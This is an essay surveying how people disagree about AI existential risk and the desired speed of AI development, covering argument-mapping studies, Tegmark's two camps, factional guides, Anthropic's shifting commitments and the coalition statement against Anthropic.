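Two projects have tried to find exactly where people disagree about the danger. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) used language models to analyse the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running American interview programme. The models listed the stated and unstated premises behind each guest's conclusions about AI, then sorted them into facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Two models did each step separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

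The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the two conclusions were incompatible. For each incompatible pair, the researchers used the models to look for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. They did the same for conclusions about jobs. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, each kind's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises.

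| Kind of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
| Facts about the present | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Values | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

Causal claims and forecasts together made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk, and values only about a ninth. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AIs could repair the damage done by bad ones. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few conclusions on that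 subject to be sure of the difference.

Koçak and colleagues also cite a project in which opposing experts spent months discussing AI risk. It too found that the experts disagreed mainly about forecasts and how AI would behave.

These results are good evidence that people disagree about danger mainly because they make different predictions, but weaker evidence that the same is true of speed. "AI will probably not wipe us out" is a prediction, so people defend it with other predictions, whereas "We should build AGI as soon as possible" is a recommendation, which also needs a premise about what is worth having. Values may matter more when a conclusion is closer to a recommendation. For example, Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but Dalio thinks this calls for urgent action and Altman doesn't. Of their four root disagreements, two were causal and two were about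 values.

People also often leave their values unstated. The models had to infer about 43% of the premises about values, compared with 9% of the factual ones. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, so the models seem to have extracted the arguments well. But podcast guests choose what to talk about, and if a guest never mentions future generations, the models may have little evidence of the guest's views about them.

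The other project, described in *We made a map of the doom debate* by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, is a tree of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Participants in the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a training programme for researchers, drew the tree, and visitors can enter their own probabilities at each branch. The first branch separates worlds in which AI makes a catastrophe more likely from worlds in which it doesn't. Suppose someone gives the first kind an 80% chance, with a 20% risk of catastrophe in those worlds and 2% in the others. Their total risk is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 16.4%. Later branches distinguish cases by whether the danger comes from one AI or several, whether a dangerous AI understands what it is doing, and whether it expects the harm it causes.

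The site can also compare two people's estimates and show which disagreements matter most. In one example, two people put the risk from a world with several powerful AIs at 10% and 15%. If the first person accepted the second's figure, their total risk estimate would rise by 2.2 percentage points, so they must give such a world about a 44% chance (2.2 / 5). If they gave it only a 4% chance, the same change would raise the total by just 0.2 points, and it would be more useful for the two people to discuss a different disagreement.

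The tree is a tool for discussion, so it doesn't have a result the way a survey does. Building it led its authors to think it much more likely that a powerful AI with good intentions could cause a disaster by mistake. The site also includes sets of probabilities attributed to prominent people, but an AI estimated these from public statements, and the people haven't endorsed them.

Readers complained that the tree had no branches for takeoff speed or for how governments might respond. One reader thought the chance of a strong treaty mattered more than several of the existing branches. A member of the project noticed a similar imbalance in another version. According to *Are we locked into P(doom)?*, that version divided AI models' abilities into a dozen parts but had only two parts for the outside world, one of which was human policy.

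This is a serious gap for anyone using the tree to choose a speed. They would have to fill it in twice, once assuming a pause and once assuming none, and compare the totals. A person whose estimate of the risk falls from 5% to 1% with a pause has a stronger safety reason to support one than a person whose estimate is 16% either way.

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what a delay would achieve. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* describes a group of "worriers", some of whom want to push ahead with AGI research because they think it is the only way to develop the safety methods people will need. Others in the group think that pushing ahead endangers everyone. This is a disagreement about a prediction, but their estimates of P(doom) wouldn't reveal it.

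### When a forecast changes

If people's forecasts determine how fast they want AI built, those who change their forecast should also change the speed they want. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

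Patel changed his mind mainly about how well AI could do AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thought it totally wrong that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work, because such models lack basic learning abilities. But he had come to believe that they could speed up AI research anyway, and that later systems would overcome this weakness.

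A new forecast like this one can move someone to a different group even if the date she wants stays the same. Imagine a listener who has always wanted superintelligence to arrive in 2033. While she expected it in 2036, she counted as an accelerationist because she wanted it sooner than the present course would bring it. If Patel persuades her that it will arrive in 2029, she no longer counts as one, because 2033 is later than she now expects it.

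A shorter forecast can also make an existing wish more urgent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if there is no slowdown. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms for the most powerful AI until safety and security catch up. An accelerationist who believed the same forecast could celebrate it, so Christiano's call for a pause also depends on his belief that going full speed has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

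Different forecasts can also lead to similar advice. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a founder of Mechanize. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed that even the lower figure made a serious plan necessary. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of an event is above 5%, it is worth taking at either 20% or 50%.

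Erdil, whose company is trying to bring automation forward, had a median date of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo, who has proposed delaying superintelligence until about 2040, expected it in 2027. Erdil wants to go faster but has the longer timeline, as one would expect from Cotra's argument. A reader who saw only a map of timelines could easily assume the reverse.

### Prediction or values

The best evidence that predictions shape a position on speed comes from a person whose hopes stay much the same while their forecast changes. Yudkowsky once wanted to build superintelligence quickly and now wants to halt its development. He still hopes that humanity's descendants will explore the stars, so his change of position seems to come almost entirely from a changed belief about what superintelligence would do.

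By contrast, the delay Bostrom could justify shrank from millions of years to a few, mainly because his later model counted only people who already exist. A simple calculation shows how both kinds of premise can decide the answer.

Suppose building AGI now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and waiting ten years would reduce the risk. About 600 million people would die during the wait, and AGI could have saved all of them. The table shows the expected number of lives that waiting would save by reducing the risk.

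| Whose lives count | Waiting cuts the risk to 5% | Waiting cuts the risk to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 400 million, so build now | 720 million, so wait |
| Those people and 8 billion future people | 800 million, so wait | 1.44 billion, so wait |

Two people who agree that waiting would cut the risk to 5% reach opposite conclusions if only one of them counts future people. If they agree that it would cut the risk to 1%, both should wait despite their moral disagreement. Values therefore matter most when the predicted benefit of waiting is moderate. People with quite different values can reach the same conclusion if they all predict that AGI is harmless, or that a short delay would make it almost perfectly safe.

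Some values can't be outweighed by any such prediction. Larry Page and Owen, the invented carpenter, could both expect digital minds to peacefully take over running the world. Page would welcome that as the next step in evolution, and Owen would want to prevent it. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they would already agree about what will happen.

Temperament may also affect what people predict. Fisher and Severini quote Geoffrey Hinton as saying that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". If he is right, new evidence may not settle some disagreements that appear to be about evidence. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that people with the same training, organisation and data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

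Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement over speed comes from beliefs and how much from values. Field asked experts about their beliefs and their preferred timing, but not how much weight they give to future generations or to human control. A survey could separate beliefs from values by asking people when they would want AGI if everyone knew it would be safe. Owen would still say "never", while Rosa, the doctor, and Ingrid, the computer scientist, would both say "as soon as possible".

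## Where the labels fit actual advocates and where they mislead

Real advocates are harder to place than Rosa and Owen. They sign statements for different reasons, work for companies whose plans they dislike, and sometimes warn the public about technology they are building. Map-makers often put the same advocate in different groups, usually because they asked different questions.

### Tegmark's two camps

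In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark divides people who already consider themselves part of the AI safety community into two camps. Those in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They typically argue that capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Those in Camp B think nobody should race, because racing would lead to loss of control, tyranny or extinction.

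Tegmark's clearest test for telling the camps apart is who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition. He invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign it and none did, although Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, as had many people in Camp B. He also finds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

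Camp B includes halt advocates and eventualists who think a race would be reckless. Camp A is harder to match to the four labels. Someone who believes nothing can stop the race may join Camp A while wishing superintelligence would come much later, as Amodei did at Davos. An accelerationist who sees no danger belongs to neither camp, because Tegmark sorts only people who worry about safety.

The difference over policy has also become less clear. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist asked for mandatory safety rules. The following month, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had drafted. People can doubt that these companies want strict rules, but their leaders no longer ask the public to rely on promises alone.

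### Wanting a stop and expecting one

Camp A usually argues that nobody can stop the race, so they should join it. Several people who replied to Tegmark agreed that nobody can stop the race but disagreed with joining it. One of them used to want to build superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but gave up that view after realising how hard it would be to make safe. This person now helps Camp B when it seems to have a chance, but expects it to fail, and so still looks for ways to keep Camp A's systems from killing everyone.

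Another person replied, annoyed that Tegmark had overlooked their position. They wanted governments to try hard for global coordination and researchers to prepare in case it fails. They also thought that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop by itself. This position is close to Camp B on what the world should do, but close to Camp A on what one company should do this year.

A reader suggested three groups that would include such people. The first thinks stopping the race is nearly impossible and works on safe superintelligence. The second thinks building superintelligence safely is nearly impossible during a race and works on stopping the race. The third is unsure about both and wants both efforts to have enough money and staff.

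A donor could want a stop and still fund the first group's work. Suppose the donor thinks humanity has a 95% chance of surviving with a treaty and a 50% chance without one, and puts the chance of a treaty at 20%. A campaign that raised the chance of a treaty to 30% would add 4.5 percentage points to the overall chance of survival (0.1 × 45). Safety research that raised the chance of survival without a treaty to 60% would add more, 8 points (0.8 × 10).

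One critic called the third group fake, arguing that most people who claim to support both efforts really support racing. Another reader offered a counterexample in Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, which has paid for technical safety research as well as public education and work that could lead to international agreements. It is reasonable to doubt a company's sincerity when it uses safety research to make its racing look responsible, but Open Philanthropy's grants show that someone could sincerely support both efforts.

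Signatures can mislead too, because people who support a prohibition may have other reasons not to sign. An employee of a leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if not for the professional consequences. An OpenAI employee feared that a prohibition would push companies or countries into developing superintelligence secretly, and objected that nobody had agreed on a definition of it. Tegmark answered that lawmakers could settle the wording once there was the political will for a ban. Another person liked the demand for scientific consensus but not the demand for public support, since the public had once opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine.

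Many replies were about the effect of naming the camps. Critics of the title thought that most people in the debate were confused and could still change their minds, but would become harder to persuade once they belonged to a side. They pointed to climate change in the United States, where belief in human-caused warming became a mark of political identity. Others answered that the camps want incompatible things, and that the shared name "AI safety" had hidden this from the public.

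Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured either. A year later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped create it. The critics had feared such a split, but Tegmark's labels may have had little to do with it. By then Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause and was selling shares to the public, which would have upset many old allies anyway.

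### Four guides to the factions

Tegmark wrote for insiders, while the news agency AFP wrote *Doomers and boosters* (2026) for the general public. The guide, published by the broadcaster eNCA, describes three groups: doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. McQue's NPR guide to the many factions appeared eleven days later.

A 2023 forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, also has three groups, but different ones. Realists worry most about what powerful people will do with AI, doomers about the end of the world, and boosters about missing the benefits. The mathematician Olle Häggström looks only at people who emphasise AI's risks, and divides them into those who think AI is dangerous because it isn't intelligent enough and those who think it is becoming too intelligent.

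The table shows where three of the map-makers put six well-known people. A reader placed Yudkowsky in Camp B, and Tegmark's own place there follows from his campaign for the 2025 statement.

| Person | AFP, 2026 | Forum post, 2023 | Tegmark's camps, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Doomer | Not placed | Camp A |
| Sam Altman | Cautious middle | Not placed | Camp A |
| Max Tegmark | Doomer | Doomer | Camp B |
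| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doomer | Doomer | Camp B |
| Yann LeCun | Accelerationist | Booster | Not placed |
| Timnit Gebru | Not placed | Realist | Not placed |

AFP groups Amodei with Yudkowsky because both warn about AI. Tegmark separates them because he groups people by whether they would race to build AGI. AFP also reports that critics call Amodei's stance hypocritical. A reader who takes "doomer" to mean "wants AI stopped" will probably agree with those critics. But Amodei's remarks at Davos showed that a person can fear AI and still have a reason to build it.

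AFP's cautious middle is defined mostly by politics. It consists of large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, that avoid being on the wrong side of a fight in Washington. AFP describes OpenAI as talking about AI's dangers "while still accelerating", so a map based on speed might well put the company with the accelerationists. LeCun's place in the "go-faster camp" is also doubtful. AFP includes him because he has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger, but someone can think AI is safe without wanting to build it quickly.

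Gebru is missing from AFP's guide because she neither warns of extinction nor calls for speed. McQue's guide includes her and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, whom AFP also leaves out. The forum post has a group that fits Gebru, but it also includes people with quite different concerns. Gebru and the scholar Kate Crawford worry about the power of large technology companies, while Klon Kitchen and Michael Lind worry about foreign enemies of the United States, especially China. Someone worried about foreign enemies might want American companies to hurry.

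The post's best example is a public debate in 2023 on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. LeCun argued that engineers would solve the problems and that AI would greatly improve society. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term, and thought job losses and disinformation mattered more. The post's author had found both LeCun and Mitchell persuasive but couldn't reconcile their arguments, and concluded that LeCun was a booster and Mitchell a realist, though they argued on the same side.

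According to the post, on almost every important issue two of the groups join against the third. This is less impressive than it sounds. When three groups answer any yes-or-no question, at least two must agree. The more interesting claim is that every pair joins up on some question:

- Doomers and realists both want more regulation than boosters do.
- Realists and boosters both think doomers exaggerate the risk of extinction.
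- Boosters and doomers both think AGI may come within a few years.

The last pairing doesn't fit LeCun, who thinks AGI needs new ideas and would probably have sided with the realists. Readers found a larger gap, since the post had no place for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who say AI is very risky and also build it. Its author accepted the criticism and considered a chart with four boxes, but preferred to keep the number of groups small because the scheme was meant to explain the debate to friends and relatives. The author also saw a need to separate positions from people. Mitchell, for example, had said in an interview that existential risk was possible but a lower priority than other problems.

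Häggström's divide would separate Mitchell and Tegmark even when they support the same law. He observes that both of his camps criticise the AI companies and want far-reaching regulation, and he once hoped they would form an alliance. He is now less confident that they will, because it is hard to campaign together when one side thinks AI is too stupid and the other thinks it is becoming too smart. He also accuses the first camp of helping the companies by persuading the public that AI can't do much.

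His example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but gave only to a few trusted cybersecurity firms because it was so good at hacking. That danger clearly came from the model's competence. The example doesn't refute the first camp's concerns, since a biased loan-approval system harms people whatever Mythos can do. The divide explains why two people who both say "slow down" may want quite different rules.

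### Anthropic

Anthropic could belong to three groups, depending on whether one looks at its warnings, its products or its conditions for stopping.

Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* describes more than 90 pages of risks in Anthropic's filing to sell shares, including "existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Amodei's own estimates are better evidence, but they are hard to pin down. He has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, but Nate Soares's *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that in a September television interview Amodei called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". He may have lowered his estimate, or he may not consider 10% high.

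Judged by its products, Anthropic would be among the companies racing to build superintelligence. Investors have given it plenty of money to continue, including more than $81 billion in a November 2026 share sale that valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Anthropic's conditions for stopping make it look like a variabilist, but they changed in February 2026, when it dropped its promises to pause alone. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the removal of those promises among its charges against Anthropic. The company still wants the world to be able to slow down, but won't stop by itself. It could once have said that evidence that its models were dangerous would change its speed. Its answer is now closer to "an agreement that binds our rivals", which is also the answer of Viktor, the defence official.

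The new condition is much harder for outsiders to test. If two companies each promise to pause if the other does, both will keep building until someone arranges an agreement, whether or not they sincerely want to pause. The best evidence of sincerity is how hard a company works to bring the agreement about. Soares makes a similar argument. He isn't confident about what a company should do in these circumstances, but thinks that anyone who takes on building superintelligence must do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

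Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei signed "Pacing the Frontier", has called for a coordinated slowdown, and wants to end sales of advanced chips to China. But the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's draft bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure Anthropic's bill was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden many state laws.

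Mowshowitz thinks opinions of Anthropic depend on how hard people believe it is to make superintelligence safe. If careful management and a sincere concern for safety are enough, Anthropic is probably the best company to build it. If the problem is much harder than that, being more careful than the competition won't prevent disaster. So two people could agree about everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about whether it should exist.

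A label for the company is also a poor guide to the views of its staff. In September 2026 the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Amodei suggested on television that Coxon hadn't mainly meant Anthropic, and Soares writes that Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Other employees stayed and signed the 2025 statement for a prohibition.

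Labels for Anthropic's supporters and critics can be just as unhelpful. The forum post counts the investor Reid Hoffman as a booster, and AFP counts David Sacks as an accelerationist. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes Hoffman defending the company after Sacks accused it of "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would help it against competitors. The two men's shared enthusiasm for AI didn't determine their views on regulation or on the company asking for it.

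### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its attempt to gain power.

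The Center's own announcement, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), calls the signers "a rare coalition". They include:

- Soares and three leaders of PauseAI, who want the race to superintelligence to stop
- Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc
- Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models
- Gary Marcus, whom the 2023 forum post counts as a realist
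- Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind both e/acc and the effort to build safe superintelligence

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that the signers "disagree on almost everything".

PauseAI's leaders and an accelerationist could sign the statement together because it doesn't ask anyone to change the speed of AI development. If every customer left Anthropic for OpenAI, the signers would have much of what they asked for, and superintelligence might arrive just as soon. PauseAI's leaders can object to Anthropic for racing. An accelerationist has no reason to object to the racing, but may dislike Anthropic's warnings, its requests for regulation or the prospect of one company controlling the technology.

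The phrase "self-serving regulation" is especially easy for people with opposing complaints to accept. The Center accuses Anthropic of weakening safety bills, so it thinks the company wants too little regulation. Sacks complained that Anthropic wanted regulation that would hurt its competitors, and someone who agreed with him could endorse the same sentence. The statement also reports Anthropic's warning about self-improving AI, but signers don't have to believe it. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is a fantasy can still call a company reckless for trying to build something the company considers so dangerous.

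Critics could reply that the statement unfairly singles out one company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described a retreat across the industry. The statement's introduction accepts that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but says that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The accusation is therefore partly about honesty, which none of the maps of speed or risk would show.

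The list of signers can also make the coalition look more balanced than it is. The website names about 90 of the more than 1,000 people who had signed by 24 November, and an organiser who wants to show a broad coalition has good reason to name the most surprising signers. Verdon's signature shows that an accelerationist can endorse the text, but not that many have.

The statement is still some evidence against Häggström's pessimism about alliances, because it was signed by both Marcus, who doubts that today's methods will lead to AGI, and Soares, who fears that they will produce superintelligence. But they agreed about a company, and agreeing on a law is much harder.

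### False binaries and the distance between camps

Häggström's two camps resemble an older division between "AI ethics", which deals with harms AI is causing now, and "AI safety", which deals with the dangers of much more powerful systems. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also separates people who fear the far future from people alarmed by today's chatbots and faked videos. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call this an "apparent conflict", but point out that it still affects how people frame debates about AI.

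The division between "ethics" and "safety" is a false binary if it forces people to choose between concerns they can hold together. A reader of the 2023 forum post described Bengio as worried about both extinction and the concentration of power. Asking about each danger separately would record both worries, whereas making him choose one label would lose one of them. The two groups can also want the same rules. A law requiring companies to report serious accidents would help people who study biased hiring software as well as people who watch for AI that escapes control.

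But people with limited time and money have to choose. A regulator with 20 inspectors can't send all 20 to both banks and frontier AI labs. The forum post predicted that the groups would disagree about the European Union's AI Act for this reason, with realists welcoming a start on problems such as privacy and doomers complaining that it overlooked the main risk. Dividing people into realists and doomers may therefore describe fairly accurately what they would do first, even though it misdescribes what they care about.

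Torres makes a different criticism, that people exaggerate how far apart effective altruists and accelerationists are. Many journalists described Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI and his return in November 2023 as a fight between the two groups. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet wide, with accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics.

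Torres uses "effective altruism" mainly to mean longtermism, the view within that movement that influencing the far future matters most. Torres accepts that the two groups disagree about the risk from AGI and about whether governments should regulate it. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or nearly zero, while many longtermists want AI development to slow down. But Verdon and longtermists both hope for a civilisation that spreads through space and keeps growing, think AGI may be necessary for this, and would accept non-biological descendants. Longtermists want to maximise value, while Verdon wants to maximise the energy that civilisation uses. Verdon has said that the two movements "align on quite a few things".

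How far apart two movements appear on a map can depend on who else the map-maker includes. A map of only these two could stretch the inch between them across the whole page. Adding AI ethics, which is 36 inches away, would make these bitter enemies appear close together.

The choice of questions matters even more. Suppose a map-maker scores three people from 0 to 10 on how fast they want AGI and on how much they value a future in space. The accelerationist scores 10 and 10, the longtermist 1 and 9, and the AI ethics researcher 3 and 0. If both questions count equally, the longtermist is about as far from the accelerationist (9.1 units) as from the researcher (9.2). If a point on the speed question counts only a tenth as much as a point on the space question, the longtermist is about 1.3 units from the accelerationist and still about 9 from the researcher.

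Torres's inch is therefore reasonable on a map of ultimate hopes. A reader replying to Tegmark cited Torres as the best-known person who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence. To someone with that view, accelerationists and eventualists make the same mistake and differ only about the date. But the date matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to stop building AI this year. On that question, an effective altruist who wants a pause is much closer to the AI ethics researcher than to Verdon.

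### When a label predicts a signature

Labels best predict who will sign a document when the map and the document address the same question. Tegmark's camps fit the Statement on Superintelligence well. The heads of the American AI companies declined to sign, and the head of PauseAI US signed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts six signers among Anthropic's current staff, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them company leaders. The fit is partly circular, because Tegmark used the statement to tell the camps apart. Running a company that builds advanced AI also didn't always predict a refusal, since Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company z.AI, signed.

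A signature is stronger evidence of a person's position when one group is much more likely to sign than the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of halt advocates but only 2% of accelerationists would sign the Statement on Superintelligence if asked. A signer who was equally likely beforehand to be either would then have a 97% chance of being a halt advocate (60/62). If 20% of halt advocates and 5% of accelerationists would sign the statement against Anthropic, the chance would be only 80% (20/25). A document that appeals to several groups is therefore a poor way to sort people.

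A letter led by Jensen Huang of Nvidia in July 2026 is a more independent test. It urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed it and that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory to decline. This matches AFP's groups fairly well, with an accelerationist leading, the cautious middle joining and the company of a "doomer" refusing. All three laboratories sell access to models that customers can't download, so protecting that business doesn't easily explain why only Anthropic refused. However, AFP published its guide about seven weeks after the letter, and three companies are too few to show that the labels would predict who signs the next letter.

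Party labels are less useful for this kind of prediction. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split on the American right between technology libertarians, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and Senator Ted Cruz, and populists such as Bannon. A speed label would separate Andreessen from Bannon, whom the label "Republican" groups together. But campaigners can overstate what the populists have in common with the left. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a spokesman for the Future of Life Institute who said that Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The same article reports that the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety group, found that the public worries more about jobs and human relationships than about extinction. Voters who join such a coalition over jobs may leave it if a proposed law deals only with superintelligence.

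Speed labels also fail when a proposal disappoints both sides. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for voluntary testing of AI models before release. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that it alienated both safety advocates and sceptics of regulation. On a map that runs from "less regulation" to "more", we would expect at least one of these groups to support it. Predicting their reactions would have required knowing what each group wanted instead, and whether it preferred a weak rule to no rule.
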